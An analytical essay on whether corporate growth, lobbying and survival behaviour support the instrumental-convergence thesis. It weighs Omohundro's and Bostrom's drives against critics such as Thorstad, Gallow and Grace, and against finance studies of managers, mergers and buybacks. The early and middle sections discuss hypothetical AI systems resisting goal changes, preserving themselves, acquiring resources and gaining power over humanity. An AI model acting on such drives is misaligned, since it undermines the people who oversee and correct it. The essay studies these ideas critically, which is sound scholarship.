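# Corporate lobbying, growth and regulatory capture as evidence of instrumental convergence

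## What instrumental convergence claims and why organizations are cited for it

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as money, influence and survival. It comes from writing on advanced artificial intelligence, where it matters because, if the claim is true, people can predict some of what a powerful AI system would do without knowing its goal. The reasoning is not specific to machines. Companies, churches, government departments and charities also have goals, and they have left long records of what they did, so people on several sides of the argument cite them.

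### Final goals and instrumental goals

An agent values a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Suppose one office worker is saving to sail around the world, another has two children to put through college, and a third plans to leave everything to a cat shelter. All three would probably accept a raise, even if none of them values money for its own sake. Money is a convergent subgoal, a means that serves a wide range of final goals.

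But the sailor may well turn down a promotion if it would keep her at a desk for ten more years. Something can be useful to nearly everyone and still not be worth what a particular person would have to give up for it. This matters a good deal when the agents are organizations with budgets.

Survival, like money, is useful for many different goals. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a machine tasked with fetching coffee. The machine can't fetch the coffee if it no longer exists, so even this modest task gives it a reason to survive.

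### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in February 2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives," meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. These systems would model and improve themselves, make their goals explicit, and act more and more like the rational agents of economic theory. They would also guard their goals against modification, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently.

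In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper in March 2008, Omohundro describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. An unplugged robot can't play chess, so almost any plan that keeps it plugged in is better by its own standard than one that doesn't. More computing power would improve its chess, so the robot has reason to acquire more. If a programmer added checkers to its goals, it would play less chess, so its present goal also counts against the change. Behavior resembling fear of death, greed and stubbornness thus follows from the goal of winning at chess and the ability to plan, without anyone building those traits in.

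Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that a wide variety of systems will develop subgoals of getting, keeping and using resources, because most goals need physical and computational resources and more resources usually allow better outcomes. He writes that if others hold the resources, an agent can get them by trade, but also by manipulation, theft or murder, unless something in its goals or in the surrounding law weighs against these.

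The 2008 talk's second argument applies more directly to firms. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles, using up its resources without ending up better off by its own standards, and others can make money from it. Omohundro argues that competition punishes such mistakes, in both markets and biological evolution, and so pushes agents toward rational behavior. But he adds that competition can only correct mistakes that some rival is currently exploiting, so a company with lazy competitors can stay irrational for a long time.

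Omohundro himself extended the argument to organizations. In *Minds Making Minds* (2011), a set of slides, he remarks that there is "nothing special about AI here" and that the drives apply to humans, corporations, animals and political groups. On a later slide, he says that economies shape corporations to maximize profit. This is in tension with the first remark, because if the economy gives corporations the same final goal, we can learn little from their similarity about what agents with different goals would do.

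### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the claim and gave it its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His thesis has two parts. The first is about usefulness: attaining certain things would raise an agent's chances of realizing its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. The second, which Bostrom infers from the first with the word "implying," is about behavior: many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes three claims where Bostrom has one thesis, and argues that the leading defenses do not establish a version strong enough to support fears of power-seeking AI.

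Bostrom discusses five convergent subgoals. The first is self-preservation, since an agent can usually do more for a future goal if it still exists. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent that stops wanting something is unlikely to bring it about. The third is cognitive enhancement, which covers better reasoning and better information. The fourth is technological perfection, the search for more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. The fifth is resource acquisition.

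He hedges nearly all of them. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. An agent may also change its goals on purpose so that others will trust it, or because others have preferences about what its goals should be. A charity that rewrites its mission statement for a large donor does something similar. He also objects to the word "drive," because nobody feels a drive to file a tax return, even though filing is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people in modern societies. It averts trouble that would get in the way of almost everything else they want.

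Bostrom's qualification about resources matters most here. His alarming conclusion, that an agent with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources without limit, concerns a superintelligence that has no serious rivals and can expand with very little effort. Even a goal as small as making 32 paperclips could be enough, because such an agent could keep gathering resources to check and recheck the count, as long as it could do so without sacrificing anything it cared about. Bostrom says that agents that can't expand so easily may often find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power. Nearly every organization in history fits this description. The thesis as Bostrom states it therefore predicts that organizations will often seek resources and will often stop. It is not refuted when an organization stops growing,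 and continued growth is only weak evidence for the unlimited version.

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) add two cautions. First, the thesis covers a wide variety of goals rather than all of them, because money and foresight hardly help with some goals, such as doing nothing. Second, the subgoals are varied, and some may be convergent even if others are not. One critic they discuss accepts that survival is convergent but denies that self-improvement is. Evidence that organizations try to survive is therefore not evidence that they try to influence politics, and each subgoal needs its own test.

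### The subgoals in organizational terms

An organization's final goal is harder to identify than a chess robot's, which is whatever its builders gave it. The mission in a hospital's charter may be to heal the sick, while the trustees care about the building fund and the managers about their salaries. The stated mission is still the natural place to begin, because it is written down and differs from one organization to the next.

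With that caution, the subgoals translate roughly as follows.

| Subgoal | What it amounts to in an organization | Where a trace might turn up |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Revenue, capital, budget, staff | Accounts, appropriations |
| Market expansion | New customers, products and territories; for a public agency, a wider jurisdiction | Sales, mergers, new mandates |
| Political influence | A say in laws, taxes and public spending | Lobbying disclosures, campaign donations |
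| Influence over one's regulator | Rules and enforcement that suit the organization | Texts of rules, enforcement records, officials' careers |
| Self-preservation | Staying clear of bankruptcy, takeover or abolition | Dates of founding and closure, rescues |
| Protection of the mission | Charters and voting rules that make the purpose hard to change | Amended charters, changes of activity |

Acquiring resources and expanding into markets both fall under Bostrom's resource acquisition, and protecting the mission is his goal-content integrity. Political influence is not a separate item on his list or on Omohundro's. The usual argument for adding it is that governments decide what an organization may do, what it must pay and sometimes whether it may exist, so influence over those decisions helps with most missions. A friendly city councillor can help a soup kitchen with a zoning problem, just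 as a tariff can help a steel company.

Writers on AI now tend to group the convergent subgoals under power. Bales and colleagues call resource acquisition, self-preservation and self-improvement "power-seeking subgoals." Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power mathematically, as the average value of a state of the world to an agent across a wide range of possible goals. They proved that in many environments the best plans for randomly chosen goals tend to lead toward high-power states. But according to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), nobody has yet produced a satisfactory general formalization of the claim that power is a convergent goal, or a formal argument for it. The case for political influence as a convergent subgoal therefore rests on informal reasoning, which makes evidence of how organizations behave more useful than it would be if a theorem had settled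 the question.

Four terms recur in those records. Lobbying is communication with officials, by an organization or its paid agents, that aims to influence a public decision. A rent, in economics, is income above what competition would allow. Rents often come from a rule, a subsidy or a barrier to entry. For example, taxi license holders collect a rent when a city caps the number of licenses. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, through its own actions, persistently steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. An investor-owned firm is a business controlled by those who supply its capital, who may also take its profits. This excludes farmers' cooperatives, which the farmers control, and charities, which may not pay out profits to owners.

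The sections below examine growth (both in resources and into new markets), political influence, influence over regulators, and self-preservation. Protection of the mission matters mainly where it conflicts with survival. Cognitive enhancement and technological perfection are left out because most organizations with rivals train their staff and buy better tools, and more evidence of this would not change the minds of believers or skeptics.

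### Organizations as precedents

Writers have compared organizations with AI for opposite purposes. Eliezer Yudkowsky has compared corporations with superintelligences, and Katja Grace has raised corporations as an objection to the standard case for AI catastrophe. A January 2026 essay on LessWrong, a web forum that has long published writing about AI risk, draws much more on history. It lists thirteen ways a superintelligent AI could go wrong and gives precedents for each. Instrumental convergence is the second, and most of its precedents are organizations.

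The essayist argues that revolutionary movements with very different programs all secured the army and police, broke rival centers of force and took over newspapers, schools and courts. The examples are the Jacobins, the Bolsheviks, the Chinese Communists, Castro's followers in Cuba and the Iranian revolutionaries of 1979. The next group is religious bodies. The medieval Church fought kings over the appointment of bishops because bishops controlled land, courts and taxes. The Jesuits, whose purpose was to defend and spread Catholic doctrine, built elite schools and placed confessors at royal courts. The last group is bureaucracies. The main example is the US Department of Homeland Security, which the essayist says began by coordinating counterterrorism and quickly gained authority over immigration, transport security, cybersecurity standards and disaster response.

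The essayist infers that none of these bureaucracies set out to maximize its own power, but each found its problems easier to solve with more authority, money and data. The essayist argues that an AI system in charge of a complex domain would face the same incentives and drift toward accumulating control even if nobody asked it to.

The mechanism is plausible, but the cases support it less than they appear to. Revolutionaries want to remake a whole society, and it is hard to see how they could do so without the state. Power is therefore close to being part of their goal, and their programs differ less than the thesis requires. Survival also skews the sample, because a revolutionary government that left the army to its enemies would probably not have lasted long enough to be cited. In the case of Homeland Security, Congress put immigration enforcement, airport security and disaster relief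 into the department in the 2002 law that created it, so legislators decided much of this accumulation at the founding. Where officials do push for a larger remit, the essay offers no way to tell whether they are thinking of the mission or of their own rank and pay.

Above all, the cases were chosen because they fit the pattern. The essayist says the method is to take a failure mode and find episodes in which a similar pattern did serious harm. This is a reasonable way to show that something can happen, but not how often, because it leaves out cases such as a monastery that stayed small and poor or an agency that did its job and closed.

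The same essay shows how easily a reader can find either convergence or drift in the history of institutions, depending on which they look for. Its thirteenth section, on value drift, describes organizations that lost their founding purpose. The Franciscans began with a vow of radical poverty but within a few generations had acquired considerable property and status. Harvard began in 1636 as a place to train Puritan ministers. The friars' property fits the prediction about resources well enough, but they acquired it at the expense of the goal it was supposed to serve. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's goals intact, which he calls in a sense more fundamental than survival.

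Stronger evidence would come from a set of organizations chosen without regard to how they turned out, such as every charity on a register or every firm founded in a given year. The question is whether these organizations show the same pursuit of resources, influence and survival even when their missions really differ.

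## What would count as evidence for or against the claim

Anyone who cites organizations in support of instrumental convergence relies on an argument with four steps:

1. Organizations have different final goals.
2. They nevertheless pursue the same subgoals, such as money, political influence and survival.
3. They pursue these subgoals because they help with the final goals.
4. Other capable agents, including AI systems, will therefore pursue them too.

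### Objections to each step

Corporations are the usual examples, but if markets shape them all to maximize profit, as Omohundro says, their goals do not really differ. It is also unclear whether an organization has a final goal in the sense the thesis requires. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses "pseudo-agents" for systems that push toward a goal without consistently taking every effective opportunity to reach it. A hospital that treats patients by routine and never looks for more effective ways to improve the town's health would fit this description. If most organizations are like this, their failure to seek power is weak evidence about agents that plan more thoroughly.

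The claim that organizations pursue the same subgoals may be only partly true. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky reviews the convergent strategies and finds that corporations show some of them some of the time.

The same behavior can have different reasons. A charity's director who asks the legislature for a larger grant may be thinking of the patients, her own salary, or the charity across the street that got one last year. The grant application looks the same in all three cases. Establishing the reason is the hardest step, and most of the evidence in later sections bears on it.

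The last step, from organizations to other agents, assumes that organizations are varied enough to represent agents in general. But all organizations consist of human beings. A convent and a car company have different goals, but they are much closer to each other than either is to a machine whose only goal is to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron, an example from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). Convergence among organizations of every kind would still cover only a small part of the range of possible goals.

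### Three claims of rising strength

"Instrumental convergence" can mean several things, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to another. Thorstad splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things are useful for achieving a wide range of goals, and *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. A third claim, which he calls *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of agents would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

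Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is larger still. Thorstad hopes that his employer will pay him every month, which is a way of pursuing money. Far fewer people would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks control of the whole world. He thinks this is partly because most people would find world domination unappealing, and not just because they expect to fail.

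The three claims require different evidence. For Goal Realization, the evidence must show whether money and influence help the organizations that have them achieve their goals. If a patients' charity gets a law changed and more patients receive treatment as a result, influence was useful to it, whether or not other charities do the same. Goal Pursuit is about behavior, so it requires a count of what organizations with different missions do, including those that could have lobbied but did not.

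No organization has been in a position to disempower humanity permanently, so Catastrophic Goal Pursuit cannot be tested directly. The closest evidence is how far organizations go at other people's expense when they have the chance. A company that bribes its inspector is stronger evidence than a trade association that hires a registered lobbyist, because registered lobbying is a legitimate way to seek influence.

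Restraint is harder to interpret because public records rarely show the reason for it. Suppose a firm could bribe an official and doesn't. If its directors are afraid of prison, they may still want influence as much as the thesis predicts. If they think bribery is wrong, their case is like Thorstad's bank example, and their restraint counts against the stronger claims.

### When power is worth its price

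Gallow also stresses that something worth having may not be worth pursuing. His example is an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the store as soon as possible. If it stopped to accumulate resources on the way, the milk would be late. A food bank with one paid employee has much the same problem, because nobody hands out food on the days she spends lobbying at the state capitol.

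He then asks what decision theory can say about a perfectly rational agent whose desires we know nothing about. He models this ignorance by drawing the desires at random. In any single decision, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two options. With more options, or a series of decisions, he finds that the agent is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires (at least in many simple cases), and toward choices that allow it more choices later.

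Gallow shows that a bias toward options that lead to more decisions is not a bias toward power or survival. For example, an agent might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette. If it plays roulette and survives, it faces the same choice again. An agent with random desires will probably play, because the roulette branch contains more possible decisions. Gallow finds no general bias toward acquiring resources or staying alive.

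Gallow considers the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

Christian Tarsney reaches a more favorable result in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He defines power as the range of outcomes an agent can bring about and how reliably it can do so. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Survival usually meets this condition, because an agent that survives can still choose to do nothing. But most real options open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals will choose.

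A version of his proof with ten possible outcomes shows why. In position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In position B, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better in A, where it can rule that outcome out, than in B, where the outcome still has a 1-in-12 chance. An agent that only wants to reach one outcome does better in B, where it has a 1-in-4 chance, than in A, where it has a 1-in-9 chance.

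Organizations differ in the same way. A museum that mostly needs its building not to burn down resembles the agent that fears one disaster, so it buys insurance. A foundation looking for a cure for a rare disease is more like the agent that wants one particular success, and it funds projects that are unlikely to succeed. It makes little sense to ask which of them is seeking more power.

The exception is an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney says such an agent would be tempted to seek power with almost any goal, unless its prospects were already very good or the drawbacks of trying were too great. The theory may predict relatively little where many agents have comparable strength and seeking power is risky and rules out other desirable things, such as a quiet private life.

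Bostrom cautions that agents with rivals may often find that acquiring more resources is not worth the effort. Organizations operate among competitors, courts, tax authorities and newspapers, so the same caution applies to their pursuit of political influence.

The theory does predict that organizations that can acquire resources more easily should try to acquire more of them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) give this idea a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions and consider an agent that cares about the state of some regions and is indifferent to others. In a region it doesn't care about, the agent has reason to take any resources that yield more than it uses to collect them, unless its goals give it a reason not to. It trades with others only as long as trade brings more than force would.

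For a company under a working legal system, force is nearly always less profitable than trade, so the model predicts ordinary honest commerce. The British East India Company had different incentives in eighteenth-century Bengal, where it had its own army and the right to collect taxes, and it behaved more like a conqueror than a merchant. But this is a single case, chosen because it fits, and the company was investor-owned. A proper test would compare many organizations with different missions as the constraints on them tightened or loosened.

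### Whether corporations are a fair comparison

Grace argues against the standard case for AI catastrophe by replacing "AI system" with "corporation." Corporations pursue goals and can do far more than any individual. Their goals differ from humanity's, and most goals give them some reason to gain more control. By the argument's logic, they should end up in charge of the future. People worry about corporations, but few expect them to end human control of the world, so Grace concludes that the argument proves too much.

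She anticipates the reply that corporations are different because they consist of humans who can rein them in, or because they are not smart or coherent enough. If so, she says, the original argument has to mention those features, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

The Arbital entry lists many differences between corporations and superintelligent AI. Many people working together can design a better airliner than one engineer could, but strategy is harder to divide among people. If a company the size of Microsoft had entered its best player of the board game Go against the world champion in 2010, it would probably have lost. Yudkowsky thinks that corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are often worse at strategy than their smartest employee.

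The people inside a company also have their own interests. An executive may pass up a profitable plan for fear of personal prosecution. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the employees who took the greatest legal risk would not collect all of the benefit. A superintelligent machine might have none of these weaknesses. It could think much faster than its opponents, run many copies of itself in perfect cooperation, and gain a lead that left it without equals. Yudkowsky therefore thinks that corporations are poor analogues and that it is a mistake to infer from them that superintelligence would be no more dangerous.

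This largely meets Grace's demand, but it also changes the argument. The danger now depends on speed, unity and the absence of rivals as well as on convergent subgoals. Grace can reply that nobody has shown that AI systems will have all of these features. She expects that many could be useful without being very coherent, and that humans with AI tools might not fall far behind. She also points out that taking over the universe would help with her own goals, including romantic ones, if it took no effort or resources, but that it would take far too much of both to consider. In her view, how much easier it would be for an AI system is an empirical question.

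Her case also has a weakness, since corporations may be safe mainly because governments constrain them. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to her on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that governments would obviously not let a company keep nuclear weapons, and might well curb any company that threatened to rival them. Governments are the most powerful organizations. They have built large nuclear arsenals, and some have seized a great deal of power and brought disaster on many people.

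A critic observed that states have conflicting goals and yet do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that deterrence helps to keep the peace between states, and that it requires the parties to be roughly comparable in power. They add that the strength of instrumental convergence depends on the environment, so an AI system whose makers kept destroying and replacing it would have stronger reasons to seek power than one that people treated well.

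If corporations are too human and too closely watched for their restraint to reassure anyone about AI, as Yudkowsky's list implies, then their lobbying cannot be much of a warning either. Evidence from organizations can still be used to test Goal Pursuit, but only for agents of moderate ability that exist alongside others of similar strength.

### How much an observation should move the odds

Evidence favors a hypothesis over a rival to the extent that the evidence is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if the rival is. The numbers in the following example are made up for illustration.

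Two hypotheses could explain why organizations seek political influence. The *usefulness* hypothesis is that they seek it because it helps with almost any mission. The *profit* hypothesis is that they seek it because they want profit, and that organizations that don't want profit mostly don't seek it. Suppose someone initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely.

Suppose someone who considers the usefulness and profit hypotheses equally likely learns that most large investor-owned firms lobby. If this had a 95 percent chance of being true under the usefulness hypothesis and a 90 percent chance under the profit hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is about 1.06, and confidence in the usefulness hypothesis rises from 50 percent to about 51. Reading about another thousand such firms would hardly help, because both hypotheses predict that most of them lobby.

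She then learns that most large cooperatives, charities and public agencies also try to influence political decisions. If this was 80 percent likely under the usefulness hypothesis but only 30 percent likely under the profit hypothesis, the ratio is now about 2.7, and her confidence rises to about 74 percent. If she had found that most of them stayed out of politics, it would have dropped to about 23 percent. Looking at organizations without a profit motive was worthwhile because the result could have counted against either hypothesis.

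The same finding is much weaker evidence against other rival hypotheses. One is that managers seek influence to raise their own pay and standing. Charities and agencies have managers too, so their lobbying might have a 70 percent chance under this hypothesis, compared with 80 percent if influence is useful to the mission. If she again started from even odds, the finding would raise her confidence in the usefulness hypothesis only to about 53 percent. To separate the two, she would have to look at what the organizations ask for. A hospice that campaigns for easier access to pain relief, at no gain to its own budget, is better evidence of usefulness to the mission than one that campaigns for a bigger grant.

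### The explanations to compare

Four explanations compete with usefulness to the mission, and each would leave somewhat different traces.

| Why organizations might pursue money, influence and survival | What the records should then show |
|---|---|
| The subgoal helps with the mission | Organizations with different missions pursue it, more so where the mission stands to gain, and stop when the cost is too high |
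| They share a goal, profit | Investor-owned firms pursue it much more than cooperatives, agencies and charities of similar size |
| It serves the managers' private interests | Growth and influence that benefit managers even where owners or the mission lose |
| They imitate one another | Organizations take up a practice after their peers do, whether or not it helps them |
| Selection, the disappearance of organizations that behaved otherwise | Higher closure rates among those that did not pursue it, whatever anyone intended |

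More than one of these can be true of the same organization, so the example's two-way contest is too simple. Some also overlap with usefulness. If charities without savings close in every recession, savings help charities stay open, even if no surviving charity saved for that reason. That wouldn't show that the savings also helped the people the charities were supposed to serve.

The strongest evidence for instrumental convergence would be organizations that seek political influence even though they have no owners to enrich, their managers gain nothing from it, and their peers stay out of politics. It would most weaken the claim if many organizations never tried to gain influence, even though they could clearly advance their missions through politics while giving up little.

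## Growth as a goal of investor-owned firms

A bakery chain with twenty shops might open another because the new shop will be profitable. Its chief executive might also open a shop that loses money because running a bigger chain raises her salary, or buy a competitor to make the chain too expensive for anyone to take over. All three look like growth in the accounts, but if the firm's goal is profit for its owners, only the profitable shop clearly serves that goal.

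Growth for protection is harder to classify. A bankrupt firm earns nothing, so owners usually gain when it avoids bankruptcy. But they also tend to gain from a takeover, because the buyer has to offer more than the market price. *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (Jensen, 1986) reports that buyers who took public companies private paid an average premium of over 50 percent. When companies bought back one particular shareholder's stake, their share prices tended to fall, apparently because a takeover had become less likely. Growth that prevents a takeover can therefore keep a company independent and its managers employed while making its owners poorer.

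### Baumol and Marris on managers who like size

In the late 1950s the economist William Baumol proposed that large firms maximize sales revenue, as long as profit stays high enough to keep shareholders content. He thought managers believed that their salaries, power and standing depended more on sales than on profit.

Suppose a boatbuilder spends $40,000 on each boat. It can sell 30 boats a year at $70,000 each, and to sell one more it has to lower the price of every boat by $1,000. (The figures are made up.)

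| Boats per year | Price of each | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $70,000 | $2.1 million | $1.2 million | $900,000 |
| 40 | $60,000 | $2.4 million | $1.6 million | $800,000 |
| 50 | $50,000 | $2.5 million | $2.0 million | $500,000 |

A profit-maximizing firm builds 30 boats. The thirty-first would sell for $69,000 but lower the price of each of the others by $1,000, so it would add $39,000 to revenue and $40,000 to cost. Baumol's managers, who maximize revenue, build 40 if the shareholders will accept a profit of $800,000. With no minimum profit, they would build 50, where revenue peaks.

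Economists can also tell the two kinds of firm apart by how they respond to a fixed cost. If the town starts charging the boatbuilder $50,000 a year for its dock, the profit-maximizing firm still builds 30 boats, because no other number would leave it better off. Baumol's managers fall short of their minimum profit and have to cut back to 37. Real firms are harder to classify, because sales today can bring profit later. Amazon lost money for years while its sales rose, and its early shareholders did very well.

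The boatbuilder's extra ten boats cost its owners $100,000 a year, but they are useful to its managers, whether a particular manager wants money, power or the respect of other executives. Size may therefore be a convergent subgoal for the people who run a firm even when it lowers the firm's profit. Economists have made a similar argument about the heads of government agencies and their budgets.

In a 1964 book on what he called managerial capitalism, Robin Marris modeled managers as maximizing the firm's growth rate instead of its sales. *Modern Microeconomics* (Koutsoyiannis, 1975) describes a model in which demand for the firm's products and its supply of capital must grow at the same pace. The size and skill of the management team limit this growth, as does a financial constraint that comes from the managers' wish to keep their jobs.

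The financial limit concerns how much profit the firm keeps. Retained profit pays for expansion, but shareholders want dividends. Patrick McNutt's *Marris Model* explains that a firm that retains too much becomes a cash-rich target for a takeover, after which the new owner may dismiss the managers. Resources and survival usually support each other on Bostrom's list, since an agent with more resources is harder to destroy, but Marris's managers have to trade one for the other.

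### Jensen and the oil companies

Jensen predicted that firms with large free cash flow would grow too much. He defined free cash flow as the cash left after a company has funded every project expected to earn more than its cost of capital, which is the return its investors could expect elsewhere at similar risk. If a company takes in $10 million and has only $6 million of such projects to fund, its free cash flow is $4 million. Owners who want profit should get that money, but managers have reasons to keep it. Paying it out leaves them with fewer resources to control, and they may later have to raise money from banks and investors and answer their questions.

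He also thought that growth benefits managers directly. He cited Kevin Murphy's 1985 finding that executives' pay rises with growth in sales, and George Baker's work on companies that reward middle managers with promotions, which creates pressure to grow because promotions require new positions. The link between pay and sales doesn't show that executives expand the firm to get a raise, since boards may pay more after a year of growth because growth is often a sign of good management.

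A study by Gordon Donaldson, which Jensen mentions in a footnote, bears more directly on instrumental convergence. Donaldson looked at 12 large companies and concluded that their managers were maximizing "the aggregate purchasing power available to management for strategic purposes" rather than the value of the firm. This purchasing power included cash, credit and anything else they could use to command goods and services. The thesis predicts almost exactly this accumulation of general-purpose means, though twelve companies are a small sample.

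Jensen's main case is the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, and oil companies expanded because they expected prices to keep rising. Then consumption fell, and the industry had too many refineries and too much oil in reserve. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, or 28 percent of the total for the 200 companies in a business magazine's survey. Jensen argues that the companies should have shrunk and paid out the cash, but they continued to drill. One analyst estimated that what 30 large firms found in 1982–84 was worth at most 90 cents for each dollar spent, and less than 60 cents by the lowest estimate. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the retailer Marcor, and Exxon bought Vydec, which made office equipment.

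Shareholders seem to have doubted oil companies' investments even before prices fell. John McConnell and Chris Muscarella found that between 1975 and 1981 an oil company's share price tended to fall when it announced more spending on exploration and development, and to rise when it announced less. They found the opposite for industrial companies. Shareholders evidently objected to growth only in an industry that had run out of good projects.

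Takeovers, and the fear of them, eventually forced the oil companies to cut back. Jensen puts the shareholders' gains from three big mergers at more than $17 billion. He also recommended debt as a way to force cutbacks. Managers can break a promise to pay dividends if they accept a lower share price, but lenders can take a company to bankruptcy court if it misses an interest payment. Both remedies work by making managers afraid for their jobs or for the firm's survival, so in these cases the desire to survive made companies smaller.

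### What happens when companies buy other companies

An acquisition is a quick way to grow, and the change in the acquirer's share price when the deal is announced roughly indicates whether its owners expect to benefit. *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (Moeller, Schlingemann and Stulz, 2003) examined 12,023 acquisitions of American businesses between 1980 and 2001, excluding those that were very small relative to the buyer. For each one, it measured the change in the buyer's market value over the three days around the announcement.

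From 1998 through 2001, shareholders of acquiring companies lost $240 billion, or 12 cents for every dollar their companies spent on acquisitions, compared with 1.6 cents per dollar in the 1980s. Where both companies had publicly traded shares, their combined value fell by a total of $134 billion, so the buyers' losses were not simply transferred to the sellers.

The average deal in those four years nevertheless raised the buyer's share price by 0.69 percent, after allowing for movements in the market. Both figures can be true because 87 of the 4,136 deals lost more than $1 billion each and $397 billion altogether, while the rest gained $157 billion. These 87 deals were about 2 percent of the total but accounted for 43 percent of the money spent. A companion paper, *Do shareholders of acquiring firms gain from acquisitions?* (2003), found that small companies' shareholders gained $8 billion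 from acquisitions and large companies' shareholders lost $226 billion.

Most acquisitions in this period are thus what one would expect of firms that grow because growth is profitable, but a few very large ones went wrong. Moeller and colleagues review earlier research that found worse results for buyers that held a lot of cash and for buyers whose managers owned few of the shares, which fits Jensen's account well. But the companies behind the 87 deals held no more cash than other buyers. They stood out for their very high share prices and paid with their own shares more often than others did. Investors had mostly welcomed their previous acquisitions. Moeller and colleagues suggest that high valuations gave managers the freedom to keep buying after they had run out of good deals.

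The managers still had too much freedom, but greed may not have been their motive. Stock options had become more common in the 1990s and tied executives' wealth more closely to the share price, so a chief executive who ruined the share price to build a larger company could lose a lot of her own money. Some probably overestimated their own judgment. The dollar figures also overstate the cost of the deals themselves. In the 87 cases, shareholders lost an average of $2.31 for every dollar spent, which is more than they would have lost if the company had bought something worthless. Part of the fall must therefore reflect investors' lower opinion of the buyer. Investors did not soon revise that opinion, and the companies went on to perform poorly.

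In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents acquire more when acquiring is easy. The merger wave fits this model, because firms with overpriced shares could easily use them to pay for acquisitions. But the growth did not help the firms make a profit, so it is better evidence about the people running them than about the usefulness of size.

### Owners who don't want to grow

Most businesses are small, and their founders often have little interest in making them large. In *What Do Small Businesses Do?*, Hurst and Pugsley (2011) used a survey of American entrepreneurs who were just starting out. Most had little desire to build a large company and no plans for a new product. The typical plumber or lawyer expected the business to stay small for the foreseeable future. More than half of the entrepreneurs gave nonfinancial reasons for starting their business, such as wanting flexible hours.

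These owners run their own firms, so there is no conflict between owner and manager. Their final goals differ from one another and from profit. If growth were worth pursuing for nearly any goal, more of them should want it. For someone who went into business to choose her own hours, having ten employees would mostly mean having to be available when they need her. Growth would bring in money but take away the control over her hours that she wanted the money for. Worker-owned firms weigh growth differently, since each new member may share in the profit.

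Some owners may say they want to stay small because they don't expect to get a loan or find enough customers. In later work on why most firms stay small, Hurst and Pugsley argue that nonfinancial rewards are an important part of the answer, but their model leaves out risk and the difficulty of borrowing, so it can't show how much those matter. The survey finding is evidence against a general desire to grow, but not against other subgoals. A plumber who doesn't want to expand may still work hard to stay in business and would be glad of higher prices.

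### Large companies that give money back

Large firms return a great deal of cash to shareholders, which they would not do if they wanted resources without limit. *S&P 500 Q3 2025 Buybacks Post Modest 6.2% Gain* (S&P Dow Jones Indices, 2025) reports that the large American companies in the S&P 500 index spent a record $1.02 trillion on buying back their own shares and paid $665 billion in dividends in the 12 months to September 2025, nearly $1.7 trillion in all. Buybacks rose again in 2026, to $825 billion in the first three quarters, 15 percent more than a year earlier, according to figures on the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *AI投资热潮未阻美股回购步伐* (2026). The practice has also spread beyond a few giants, with 52 percent of the companies in one global index buying back shares in 2025, up from 36 percent a decade before, according to *Global share buybacks surge to $1.46trn in 2025* (Hawker,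 2026).

For an investor-owned firm, however, paying its owners is the final goal. A company that pays a dividend is achieving that goal, as Russell's machine does when it delivers the coffee. Payouts are therefore strong evidence that these companies don't accumulate resources as an end in itself, but they are not evidence that resources are useless to the companies. Payouts also don't show that managers want to give up the money, because shareholders can pressure managers by voting against directors or selling to a corporate raider. An agent without owners would not face this pressure.

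Firms also adjust their payouts as their investment opportunities change. *AI에 돈 쏟아붓더니···美 빅테크, 주주환원 15년 만에 최저* (김, 2026) reports that five of the largest American technology companies had record cash flows in 2026 but cut the share paid to shareholders from 27.4 percent to 9.3 percent, because they were spending so heavily on data centers for AI. Meanwhile, banks and energy companies bought back more of their shares. Firms would behave this way if they grew where they expected a profit and paid out the rest. But the oil companies behaved the same way in the 1970s, when they too expected prices and demand to keep rising. The returns on the data centers will show which comparison is right.

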